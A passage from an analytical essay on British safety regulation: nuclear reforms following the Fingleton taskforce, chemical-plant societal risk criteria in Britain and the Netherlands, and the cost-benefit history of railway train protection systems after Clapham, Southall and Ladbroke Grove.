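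In ONR's own 2024 stakeholder survey, which received 150 responses, 72 percent agreed that ONR acts proportionately, and 75 percent said that its enforcement matched the severity of the breach. These results count against the idea that most of the industry finds ONR unreasonable. They are weaker evidence about the ratchet, because a company that has come to see an expensive standard as normal may sincerely call the inspector who enforces it proportionate.

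### Factors of 10 and 1

According to Fingleton, the industry has interpreted gross disproportion as a factor that depends on where a plant's risk lies between the two boundaries. At the BSL, a company may refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its safety benefit. At the BSO, the factor is 1, so a company may refuse any measure that costs more than its benefit.

A plant at the BSL would therefore have to adopt a measure that costs four times its benefit, but a plant at the BSO would not. The lower factor is more lenient than the minimum of 2 that HSE suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry.

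A factor of 1 already removes the bias towards safety, so it is hard to blame the word "gross" for the excesses that Fingleton describes at very low doses. He also reports that most ALARP assessments in the industry rely on qualitative arguments, with little analysis of cost. If companies rarely calculate the ratio, changing the one that the law requires won't affect many decisions, so his recommendation that they use cost-benefit analysis more widely may matter more than the change of wording.

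### A presumption instead of a safe harbour

Recommendation 6 asked the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because what is tolerable depends on how society values the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. A minister setting the boundaries can take this benefit into account, unlike an inspector judging a filter.

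The taskforce considered a "safe harbour", a fixed dose below which the law would treat a risk as ALARP. It preferred that the government direct ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive discharges in England, to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".

The taskforce says only that directions would establish the right presumptions, but a presumption would differ in practice from a safe harbour. Under a safe harbour or a de minimis rule, an operator could ignore a cheap new valve that would halve the remaining risk. Under the presumption, the regulator would normally leave the operator alone, but it could still act if the case for the valve was strong enough. It could also act if the original risk estimate turned out to be wrong, which a fixed dose would not allow.

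The direction would apply to the regulators and leave the employer's duty in the 1974 Act unchanged. But in a dispute over a risk below the boundary, the inspector would need a good reason to ask for more, whereas at present the company has to show that it has done enough. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* makes a similar suggestion about paperwork, that one line of justification should be enough for a risk below such a threshold.

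Under Recommendation 7, regulators should review their numerical targets and bring them into line with the new definitions and with international levels, and companies, not regulators, should identify the good practice that applies to them. The ICRP recommends that planners allow the public no more than 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, and operators in Canada and Japan typically use 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. Those figures are ceilings that operators must still try to get below, whereas the British figure of 0.02 mSv is the level at which the regulator stops asking for further reductions. The British and international figures are therefore comparable only if Fingleton is right that everybody treats the British one as a target.

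Recommendation 8 was to use secondary legislation to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. The change partly follows Lord Mance's criticism in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. A decision would depend on the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any official guidance. It would also depend on whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". This last factor does more than remove a bias towards safety, because two plants with identical risks and costs could have different duties if ministers considered one more desirable.

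### What the government kept

In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government agreed that 0.02 mSv was overly conservative and promised to carry out the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. But it kept the legal dose limits, the LNT model and the tolerability framework. This was a fairly cautious choice compared with that of the United States, which was moving to abandon ALARA at the time.

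The government announced an independent expert panel to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for the nuclear sector, and gave it until June 2026 to report. The regulators would then revise their guidance. The government did not issue the direction Fingleton wanted, but it promised further action if the panel's work failed to achieve the same result.

The government also softened recommendation 8. Fingleton wanted to remove the gross disproportion test, but the government said it would define the term in legislation so that nuclear employers knew what it meant. A definition could set the factor close to 1, effectively removing the test, or it could preserve a large bias towards safety. The government promised a consultation by summer 2026 and final changes by the end of the year. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, a minister said the clarification would not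 reduce protection for workers or the public.

That promise is hard to reconcile with a lower disproportion factor, at least if "protection" includes the measures that companies have to take. If a measure costs four times what its benefits are worth, lowering the factor could mean that the law no longer requires it. The government could reply that the money would do more good elsewhere, or that faster construction would replace more dangerous sources of power. Those may be good reasons to accept slightly less protection from one hazard, but by giving them the government would concede that there is a trade-off.

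The government also plans legislation that may matter more. It would let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security in its decisions. HSE's 2001 framework left these matters to ministers. If ONR weighs them when judging a particular plant, it will include the benefits of nuclear power in a comparison that has traditionally covered only the risk and the cost of reducing it.

### The regulator's new numbers

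On 27 July 2026, ONR (2026) published draft principles for consultation. It proposed to rename the BSOs "Regulatory Focus Levels" and to raise several of them:

| Yearly dose in normal operation | Old BSO | Proposed level |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Person off the site | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

For faults that the designers must plan for, the level for people off the site would rise tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv.

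The new name is meant to address the complaint that companies mistook an objective for a requirement. ONR says that the levels are not targets for operators, and that inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets them. The old policy was similar, so the new name will help only if inspectors and companies behave differently.

ONR says it chose 0.1 mSv after considering potential doses around existing and modern plants and how accurately they can be measured. It does not derive the figure from a level of risk. Using the usual estimate of risk per unit of dose, 0.1 mSv a year corresponds to an annual risk of death of one in 200,000, five times the risk that HSE called broadly acceptable. If 20,000 people in a town all received that dose every year, the model would predict one death every ten years, compared with one every fifty years at the old level. This is not a forecast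 of extra deaths, because real doses around a plant vary from person to person and the legal limit stays at 1 mSv.

But the government said it was keeping both the framework and LNT, which together still give 0.02. The panel could resolve the mismatch by setting a higher broadly acceptable risk for nuclear sites. Alternatively, ONR could say openly that its focus level only describes how it uses its inspectors, and that some risks below it are not broadly acceptable in HSE's sense. Either would be clearer than leaving the two numbers as they are.

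### Late definitions and continuing objections

ONR published the draft before receiving the panel's findings and said it would update its risk framework once it had them. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that, according to the Centre for British Progress, only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly. The risk definitions were more than 90 days late. Neither the panel's report nor the consultation on gross disproportion appears to have been published by mid-November, although public information is sparse. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), which closed on 18 September, gives December as the target for the final principles.

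ONR has moved faster on relevant good practice. Wangmo describes a new policy stating that good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it. The policy lists sources that inspectors may consider, from approved codes to practice in other industries and countries. It could discourage comparisons like the one that caused the argument over the lift limit, because inspectors would have to think about whether a practice was relevant before relying on it.

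The regulator says it can speed up without lowering standards. In World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, promises to be "more agile in enabling nuclear delivery and unwavering on safety". ONR has also revised its guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety cases, and it now coordinates the other regulators on large projects. Much of this concerns duplication and delay, which can be reduced without adding risk. The higher dose levels are different, because ONR will no longer press for some reductions it might previously have sought.

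Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, researchers at the University of Sussex, reject the reform more generally. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reform rests on assumption, plays down safety risks and denies trade-offs. They also object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, and suggest that the government wants to preserve the industrial base for building nuclear submarines, at a cost of more than £5 billion a year.

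Their point about alternatives partly weakens Fingleton's climate argument. He assumes that a reactor replaces gas when he credits it with saving 4.8 million tonnes of carbon. If the country would otherwise build wind farms and storage, delaying the reactor by a year does less harm, and there is less reason to relax a safety requirement to avoid the delay. The taskforce was not asked to compare these alternatives, but somebody should do so before safety decisions take the benefits of nuclear power into account. The objection is weaker in the case of the air filters. If they really prevent so little harm for so much money, they are poor value whether or not Britain needs more reactors.

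On 12 November 2026, the heads of Britain's nuclear companies and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply to a government letter about excessive caution. They warned that the country risked a gap in its energy security without urgent reform (nuclear-news, *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call for*, 2026). Fingleton had argued that good decisions need some tension between the company that makes a safety case and the regulator that questions it. ONR will have to preserve that tension while working more closely with the companies it inspects, although the joint letter doesn't show that the tension has gone.

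## Chemical plants in Britain and the Netherlands: limits on accidents that kill many people

The boundaries in the nuclear framework are set in terms of one person's yearly risk of death. A chemical plant beside a housing estate could meet them for every resident and still have a real chance of killing hundreds of people in one accident. British and Dutch regulators therefore added criteria for societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people, but the two countries weigh large accidents very differently.

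### Shoppers and shift workers

The 1992 revision of HSE's nuclear document, which ONR now publishes, gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous site. Someone living on that spot would face a risk of one in 100,000 a year. A customer who shops there for two hours a week is there about one eighty-fourth of the time, so her risk is roughly one in 8 million a year, well below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But the shop is full of people all day, and a major accident would be a disaster. HSE's planning advice therefore treated such buildings as equivalent to a number of houses. A shop with 100 people inside at its busiest counted as ten houses, as did a hotel with only 25 people.

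Shift work causes a similar problem. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, a presentation by Neilson and Nicholls (an HSE official and a consultant), reports that some operators suggested dividing the risk of a job by the number of shifts or teams, since each worker is on site for only part of the time. By that method, a company that replaced three teams with five would cut each worker's risk by 40 percent, although an explosion would be just as likely and would kill just as many people. HSE limits such arguments by assessing a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure. Otherwise an employer could reduce individual risk by regularly replacing its workers.

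### Reading an F-N curve

An F-N curve puts societal risk on a graph. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the process area | 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Explosion that reaches nearby houses | 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
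| Toxic cloud over the town | 200 | 1 in 100,000 |

To find F for 50 deaths, we add the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least 50 people:

0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011 per year, or about 1 in 9,100

Only the toxic cloud kills 100 or more people, so F for 100 deaths is 1 in 100,000. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F for one death is about 1 in 900. The curve therefore falls in steps from left to right.

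The expected number of deaths at this plant is 0.013 a year. A plant that killed one worker every 77 years on average, and never endangered anyone else, would have the same expected number but a different curve.

The right-hand end of a curve is usually the least reliable, because there have been few very large accidents. HSE could count fires that killed ten or more people, since Britain had about one a year. But its 1992 figures for disasters at chemical complexes were expert estimates based on component failures, accidents elsewhere and judgments about local conditions.

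### Canvey Island and the 1-in-5,000 criterion

The British limit on accidents that kill many people comes from the case of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside oil and chemical installations and companies planned two more refineries. A public inquiry in 1975 recommended revoking planning permission for one refinery and investigating the total risk to residents. The local MP later complained in Parliament that the government had used the investigation as an excuse to delay the revocation (Hansard, 1978).

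The employment secretary reported in Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979) that HSE had investigated and concluded that no plant needed to close if the owners made the recommended improvements. Ministers later judged the improved situation just tolerable.

In 2001, HSE used that judgment to propose a general criterion, under which an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion covers everything one company controls at a site, or a whole pipeline. HSE warned that it might not suit risks as different as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. It also said its criteria were guidelines to interpret "with commonsense".

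The Canvey decision is a weak basis for a national limit. Ministers accepted the risk at one place where the plants already existed and closing them would have been costly. That doesn't show that the residents found the risk tolerable, let alone that people elsewhere would. The 1992 document also used the Canvey study to derive a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, but for accidents killing 500 people rather than the 50 in the 2001 criterion. HSE did not explain this tenfold difference when it set out the criterion, so the number looks more like a policy choice than a measurement of what the public had accepted.

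HSE's guidance for chemical sites extended the criterion to other numbers of deaths by drawing a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. Along this line, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths stays the same:

largest tolerable frequency = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths

This gives 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths and 1 in 20,000 for 200. The imaginary plant with three accidents stays below the line throughout, so its risk is tolerable if the operator has made it ALARP.

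### How COMAH scales the analysis to the risk

The operator has to show this under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which apply to sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, Rushton and Finch (2018) trace these rules to a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 workers, and a 1976 dioxin release at Seveso, Italy. The current British regulations, from 2015, require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, which HSE interprets as ALARP. Rushton and Finch argue that the underlying duty was not new, and that COMAH mainly requires companies to share their reasoning with the regulator.

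How much reasoning a safety report needs depends on the danger to people nearby. In HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, the extent of an accident is roughly how far its effects reach, and its severity is what those effects do to people. The same accident at two identical chlorine tanks would have the same extent, but it would be more severe at a tank beside a town, so that tank's operator must make a stronger case.

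Under HSE's COMAH guidance, an operator had to ask what more it could do to reduce the risk, and then explain why it had not done so. For a small risk, it could answer in words and point to good practice. Inspectors expected rough numerical estimates for risks closer to the tolerability limit, and a full quantified risk assessment for the highest risks. Such an assessment estimates the frequency and consequences of each accident. An inspector could decide how much detail to ask for by making a quick estimate from the worst accident's death toll and frequency. HSE set the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times below the limit, at 1 in 500,000 a year for an accident with 50 deaths.

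Operators can make their risks look smaller by how they sort accidents into casualty bands. HSE warns that a company may put an accident it expects to kill between 50 and 150 people in the band for 20 to 100 deaths.

By the end of January 2026, HSE had withdrawn the COMAH guidance. A joint forum of regulators and industry has drafted a new guide to risk assessment, and CATCH (2025), an industry network, gave 27 February 2026 as the deadline for comments. Published good practice was scarce and enforcement inconsistent, according to Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*. Neilson and Nicholls describe a method in which the operator combines all its major accidents into one F-N curve for the site and compares the curve with HSE's criteria. Combining them matters because a site could exceed the criteria even if each accident met them on its own.

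How HSE would respond to a failure is less clear. Under the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". Operators were supposed to adopt cheap improvements voluntarily and make larger ones when they replaced old equipment. But *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major hazards, requires a company to adopt a measure if either individual or societal risk makes it reasonably practicable. If inspectors still follow the more lenient policy, the criterion for 50 deaths has much less force than it appears to.

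### The largest sum a plant must spend

In HSE's example of a chemical plant, an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in each of 25 years. HSE values the injuries in the same way as the deaths:

| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing each | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
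| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Without a disproportion factor, the company would have to spend up to £9,283 to eliminate the risk. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, and with a factor of 10 the limit is about £93,000. If a measure only halved the frequency of the explosion, the limit would also halve.

HSE expects the company to justify any lower factor, and the company may be able to use HSE's own guidance to do so. For 20 deaths, the line with a slope of −1 puts the tolerability limit at 1 in 2,000 a year. This plant's frequency is one-fiftieth of that, which is fairly close to broadly acceptable. Inspectors' guidance gives a minimum factor of 1 or 2 for risks near that level. If the risks to individuals are also low, the company could argue for a spending limit between £9,283 and about £18,600. HSE could reply that an explosion in a built-up area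 deserves more weight. The choice of factor therefore changes the spending limit more than any of the injury figures do.

The estimated frequency of an accident matters at least as much. HSE tells inspectors that these estimates may be wrong by ten times or more. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the limit with a factor of 10 rises from £93,000 to £930,000. So a company can't reject a £200,000 measure just because it costs about twice the £93,000 limit, unless its estimates are cautious. It also can't use the calculation to avoid relevant good practice or to defend an intolerable risk.

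The example also counts only casualties. In 2005, explosions and fires at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire killed nobody, but *Modelling the human and economic costs of major industrial accidents* reports an estimated cost of £894 million, including £625 million to businesses. If the explosion in HSE's example caused the same losses, they would add 894,000,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £223,500 to the expected cost, about 24 times the value of the casualties.

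HSE allows for some of this. A company has to subtract the value of any damage to itself that a measure would prevent from the measure's cost, and it can count avoided environmental harm and evacuation as benefits. But HSE's list of benefits does not include avoiding lost trade at neighbouring firms, so the calculation may undervalue safety at a plant surrounded by other businesses.

### Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

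Apart from the disproportion factor, HSE's calculation counts 20 deaths in one explosion the same as 20 deaths in separate accidents. The line with a slope of −1 does the same, because it allows an accident that kills ten times as many people to happen a tenth as often. An authority that wanted to give large accidents extra weight would make the line steeper.

Suppose a regulator can prevent either an accident that kills 200 people once in 10,000 years or one that kills three people once in 100 years. Preventing the large accident saves an expected 0.02 lives a year, and preventing the small one saves 0.03. But if the regulator multiplies each accident's yearly probability by the square of its deaths, the large one scores 4 and the small one 0.09. The regulator will then prevent the large accident and accept more deaths in the long run.

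This is a serious drawback, but a regulator might accept it because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community in a way that scattered deaths do not. These effects may not grow with the square of the death toll, however. The withdrawn COMAH guidance cited research that cast doubt on such mathematical weights, and instructed inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

HSE still expects judgments about gross disproportion to reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, and the method that Neilson and Nicholls describe includes an "aversion disproportion factor". This approach is more flexible than a steeper line, but it leaves each inspector to decide how much extra weight to give a large accident.

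### The Dutch limits

Dutch policy built the aversion into a line. Its guide value for group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, falls with the square of the number of deaths:

guide frequency = 0.001 ÷ (number of deaths)²

| Deaths or more | British limit, slope −1 | Dutch guide line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
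| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The risk at the plant in HSE's cost-benefit example is one-fiftieth of the British line. If all 20 victims lived outside the site, the risk would be four times the Dutch line. The risk at the imaginary plant with three accidents would be about 400 times the Dutch line.

In practice, the British and Dutch limits differ less than their figures do. The British line marks the top of the tolerable region, and operators must still reduce risks that fall below it. The Dutch line was a guide, and an authority could approve a development above it by explaining why.

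The Dutch limit on individual risk is binding. It caps the risk of death at one in a million a year at homes and other vulnerable buildings near a site, calculated for someone who stays there all the time without protection. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists one in a million for new Dutch facilities, one in 100,000 for existing ones and one in 10,000 for large industrial plants in Britain. The British figure is again the top of the tolerable region, so the hundredfold gap between it and the limit for new Dutch facilities overstates how much more lenient Britain is. For proposed housing near a plant, HSE uses much lower figures. It generally advises against a significant development if the individual risk is above ten in a million, raises no safety objection below one in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between.

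In the late 1980s, Dutch policy also set a negligible level for individual risk at one in 100 million a year, a hundredth of the limit. The government later dropped the negligible level but kept the limit, so the policy no longer gave a number below which a risk could be ignored.

The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, kept the individual limit but changed how authorities treat group risk. They now start from "attention areas" around a site, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people indoors without extra protection. A council that wants to put homes there has to consider how to protect the residents, for instance with stronger buildings or by choosing another place. Planners can use a map of these areas more easily than an F-N curve. However, the areas depend mainly on how far an accident's effects would reach, so a company gets less credit for making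 the accident unlikely.

### What a fixed limit gains and loses

A fixed individual limit gives every neighbour the same minimum protection. Under ALARP, a family may have to accept a larger risk if safety improvements at the plant beside them are expensive. A fixed limit also lets developers see where they can build housing without waiting for the operator and the regulator to agree about costs.

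But the limit applies however much the last reduction costs. One company may have to spend millions of pounds to lower a risk from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million, while a company already at 0.9 has to do nothing more. The estimates are rarely accurate enough to tell the two figures apart.

Regulators who use fixed numerical limits must also calculate risks consistently. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008) criticised HSE for using quantified assessments for toxic substances but simplified methods for most flammable ones, because the results could not be added together for a site that had both. HSE also based its planning advice on the risk of receiving a "dangerous dose", which would kill only susceptible people, but based its general criteria on the risk of death. The Board recommended using the risk of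 death for both, and considering the total population near a site when deciding on new development.

Both systems have more difficulty with existing homes than with new ones. Refusing permission for a new house costs far less than moving a family or rebuilding a plant, so HSE gives stricter advice about new housing than it can enforce for existing houses. The Board observed that this made HSE look too cautious about new developments and too tolerant of risks to existing residents. A single limit for new and existing homes would treat residents equally, but somebody would have to pay for the changes.

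A case-by-case duty can require more than a limit does. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* advises designers to start with the safest practicable option and move to the next safest only if they can show that the first is not reasonably practicable. HSE also expects a new plant to be no riskier than the best existing plants of its kind, even if a more dangerous design would meet the numerical criteria.

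Outsiders find such a duty harder to check. A resident can look up whether a house lies inside a risk contour, but cannot easily judge whether a company was right to refuse to spend £100,000 on a safety measure. Operators have also been reluctant to tell HSE how many people an accident might kill, because their safety reports go on a public register.

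## British railways: train protection and the price of a life saved

In 1995, the British government announced in Parliament that it would not fit the whole railway with Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which monitors a train continuously and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. Within five years, two crashes that ATP could have prevented had killed 38 people. The government had already ordered a cheaper system before the second crash, but that system also cost far more than its safety benefits were worth.

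### Clapham Junction and the target of absolute safety

On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in London and then struck a third. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. During work on the signals, someone had left an old wire connected at one end and loose at the other, where it touched metal. The stray current stopped a signal from turning red when there was a train beyond it.

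Hidden (1989), the barrister who led the inquiry, wrote in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* that he wanted to bring the risk of another such accident "as near to zero as was humanly possible". He welcomed British Rail's target of "absolute safety", but also described how little control the company had over its spending. It had a legal duty to break even, the government capped its outside funding, and ministers could reject large investments. The transport secretary had promised its chairman only "sympathetic attention" to major safety proposals.

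The Hidden inquiry into the Clapham accident recommended fitting automatic train protection (ATP) to the network after pilot schemes, according to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*. ATP addressed the danger of drivers passing red signals, which already worried the railway inspectors. This was happening as many as 800 times a year, and the number had been rising. ATP would not have prevented the Clapham accident, because the signal itself was wrong.

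### Fourteen million pounds per death

British Rail tested automatic train protection (ATP) on the Great Western and Chiltern lines, and by 1994 had shown that it worked but was very expensive for what it achieved. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) puts the cost of fitting the whole network at £482 million over 20 years and the benefits at £57 million, of which £25 million was for preventing deaths and injuries and £32 million for preventing damage and disruption.

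The calculation used a value of preventing a fatality (VPF) of £784,000, which gives the cost per death avoided:

£25 million ÷ £784,000 = about 32 deaths

(£482 million − £32 million) ÷ 32 = about £14 million per death

These are equivalent deaths, which count each injury as a fraction of a death. The calculation also discounted future costs and benefits by 8 percent a year, so ATP would have prevented more than 32 equivalent deaths. If the benefits had come evenly over the 20 years, the undiscounted total would have been about 65, or just over three a year.

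HSE advised that network-wide ATP was not reasonably practicable by its usual criteria. The cost was about 8.5 times the total benefit. This was below HSE's highest disproportion factor of 10, but HSE reserved that factor for high risks, and train travel was fairly safe.

The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted the advice. In Hansard (1995), he said that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3 percent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money. He kept the pilot schemes running, supported ATP on new high-speed lines and asked for cheaper ways to protect the most dangerous places. One of these, a device to remind drivers stopped at a red signal not to set off again, might deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefits.

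That July, an MP claimed that fitting ATP to the lines that carried 80 percent of passenger traffic could have saved dozens of lives in the previous five years. A minister replied that the MP's figures were wrong (Hansard, 1995). On Evans's figures, ATP across the whole network would have prevented about 16 equivalent deaths in five years.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London, and the crash killed seven people. The train had ATP on board as part of the pilot scheme, but the system was not in use. An older system, which sounds a warning in the cab as the train approaches a red signal, was also off because of an unrepaired fault. Dyer reports that such faults had been occurring on the company's trains almost ten times a week. The accident is therefore weak evidence about the 1995 decision, because the railway had already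 paid for the equipment that would have prevented it.

The accident at Ladbroke Grove, also in west London, is a better test of the decision. On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal and hit a high-speed train almost head-on, killing 31 people and injuring more than 350. Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit ATP, although the route was part of the trial. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, criticised the driver's training but found the decision on ATP "reasonable", according to Railway Gazette.

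### The cheaper system

The work that Mawhinney requested led to the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Two loops on the track before a signal act as a speed trap. The first starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second too soon while the signal is red. Another pair of loops at the signal stops any train that passes it at red, whatever its speed.

TPWS does not supervise the train between these points. The basic version could stop a train with good enough brakes from 74 miles per hour within the usual safety margin beyond a signal, but about a third of the network allowed speeds above 75. It would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall.

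The government made TPWS compulsory in the summer of 1999, a few months before Ladbroke Grove. The regulations required ATP where reasonably practicable and otherwise TPWS, so nobody had to show that TPWS itself passed the ALARP test. As the estimates in Evans show, it might well have failed:

| | ATP (1994) | TPWS (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over 20 years | £482 million | £550 million |
| Value of casualties prevented | £25 million | £59 million |
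| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million |
| VPF used | £784,000 | £1.25 million |
| Equivalent deaths prevented | 32 | 47 |
| Net cost per equivalent death | £14 million | £11 million |

The last two rows are derived from the others. TPWS, the cheap alternative, ended up costing about as much as the original estimate for ATP, although Evans thinks that estimate was too low. The figures don't show that TPWS was better value, because the columns use different prices and Evans discounted only the ATP figures.

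HSE used a higher value of £2.65 million per death when it assessed TPWS (Hansard, 2002). This was roughly equivalent to the £3.46 million, in later prices, that the industry applied to accidents with many deaths or risks close to intolerable. At £3.46 million per death, the casualties prevented would be worth about £163 million, and the cost of TPWS minus the savings on damage would still be about three times that.

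Cullen and John Uff, the professor who had led the Southall inquiry, then held a joint inquiry into train protection. Their 2001 report supported TPWS as a stopgap, which they expected to reduce the likelihood of deaths from trains passing red signals by about two-thirds. They also wanted regulations requiring all trains running at over 100 miles per hour to have the European Train Control System (ETCS), a modern form of ATP, by 2010.

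Uff and Cullen acknowledged that any future ATP system would cost many times more than cost-benefit analysis could justify. They thought this analysis should inform the decision but not be the only criterion, and they found general agreement that the money should be spent. But nobody had asked them whether the systems were worth their cost, and they left it to the government to choose between these systems and other rail or road safety schemes. A later review, HSE's *Train Protection*, found many weaknesses in the industry's economic analysis of ETCS but agreed that the inquiry's timetable was inappropriate.

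### Fewer crashes after red signals

Drivers passed 771 red signals in 1994/95 and 596 in 1999/2000, before TPWS was in general use. This count is a poor measure of what TPWS achieved, because a train can still pass a red signal before the system stops it. TPWS mainly prevents collisions after a train has passed the signal.

The accident record is more useful. Evans reports no fatal accidents of the kind ATP would prevent between 2003, when TPWS installation finished, and early 2012. Such accidents were already rare. If they had continued at one every three years, there would have been about a 7 percent chance of none in eight years. This is fairly good evidence that TPWS worked, though better driver training and track layouts may also have helped.

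Estimates of how much TPWS reduces risk vary. In 2002, the industry expected it to remove more than 80 percent of the risk that ATP would prevent (Hansard, 2002). A more recent planning document published by Railway Gazette puts the reduction at 60 percent, with TPWS fitted across about 40 percent of the network, mostly at high-risk places.

TPWS had already removed most of the risk, so a full protection system would prevent fewer deaths than it would have in 1995 and was harder to justify. The Office of Rail and Road, the railway regulator, concluded in ORR (2021) that fitting ETCS purely for train protection was not reasonably practicable, although companies could add it when they replaced old signals. The industry had meant to stop relying on TPWS by 2009, but *Signalling system evolution and historical context* predicts that it will stay in use for many more years.

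### How the industry decides now

Railway companies now follow *Taking Safe Decisions* (2019), guidance from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body. The guidance covers choosing between options, making a change safely and monitoring the results. RSSB also provides a spreadsheet for comparing costs and benefits, described in *Make smarter choices with our Cost-Benefit Analysis Tool*.

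The industry measures harm in "fatalities and weighted injuries". British Rail counted a serious injury as a tenth of a death and a slight injury as one two-hundredth, and Evans says that these weights have changed little since. Suppose a measure would prevent 0.02 deaths, 0.3 serious injuries and 4 slight injuries a year:

0.02 + (0.3 × 0.1) + (4 × 0.005) = 0.07 weighted fatalities a year

The company multiplies this by the VPF, which RSSB recalculates every year. The official value is the same for rail as for roads. HSE's figure of £2,264,000 gives a rough idea of its current size. At that value, the measure would be worth about £158,000 a year.

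The company applies the gross disproportion factor after it has used the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) to calculate a measure's safety benefit. The factor does not change the VPF, and it matters only if the measure costs more than that benefit.

The result also depends on how the company treats savings. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for the regulator and Network Rail, which owns most of the track, describes two methods:

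RSSB: (cost − savings) ÷ safety benefit

Network Rail's older level-crossing tool: cost ÷ (safety benefit + savings)

If prevented damage and disruption are treated as savings, the 1994 figures for ATP give a ratio of 18 under RSSB's method and 8.5 under the other. A company using a factor of 10 could therefore refuse ATP under RSSB's method but would have to install it under the other. Network Rail has since developed a new tool that is closer to RSSB's method.

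Arup found no settled view at Network Rail on which factor to use, except for level crossings. The company had recently commissioned work to make its factors consistent. Two other British railways, one of them high-speed, use a factor of 3. ORR also found that companies tested reasonable practicability inconsistently, and it encouraged their leaders to take RSSB's training.

The regulator does not let a company reject a precaution as unaffordable by adding up its cost across the whole business. If the cost of guarding one machine is proportionate, the company must guard it, even if it owns thousands of similar machines. The regulator also says companies need not consider the social and political reaction to an accident with many deaths, because that is "a matter for the government and regulators" (ORR).

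Evans thinks that the gross disproportion test no longer makes sense. When the Court of Appeal introduced it in 1949, there was no official value for preventing a death. The miner's widow in that case received £984 in compensation, about £27,000 in 2009 prices, whereas the official value in 2009 was £1.59 million. If the judges had the smaller sum in mind, they needed a bias towards safety to make up for it, and the higher modern value makes that bias unnecessary. This is speculation about the judges' thinking, though, and the regulator replies that Parliament would have changed the wording in 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

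### Whether anger justifies spending more

A death on the railway usually causes more public anger than a death on the road. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues that standard risk analysis pays too little attention to what causes a hazard. A driver who skids on ice may have nobody to blame, but the passengers at Southall had trusted a company that was running trains with faulty warning equipment. People who are angry about Southall may be objecting to how the company behaved, not misjudging the risk.

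This seems a good reason to hold the railway to a high standard of maintenance and to punish it for failing, but a weaker reason to spend £11 million per death prevented on new equipment. Repairing the warning system on the Southall train would have cost very little and dealt with the negligence that angered people.

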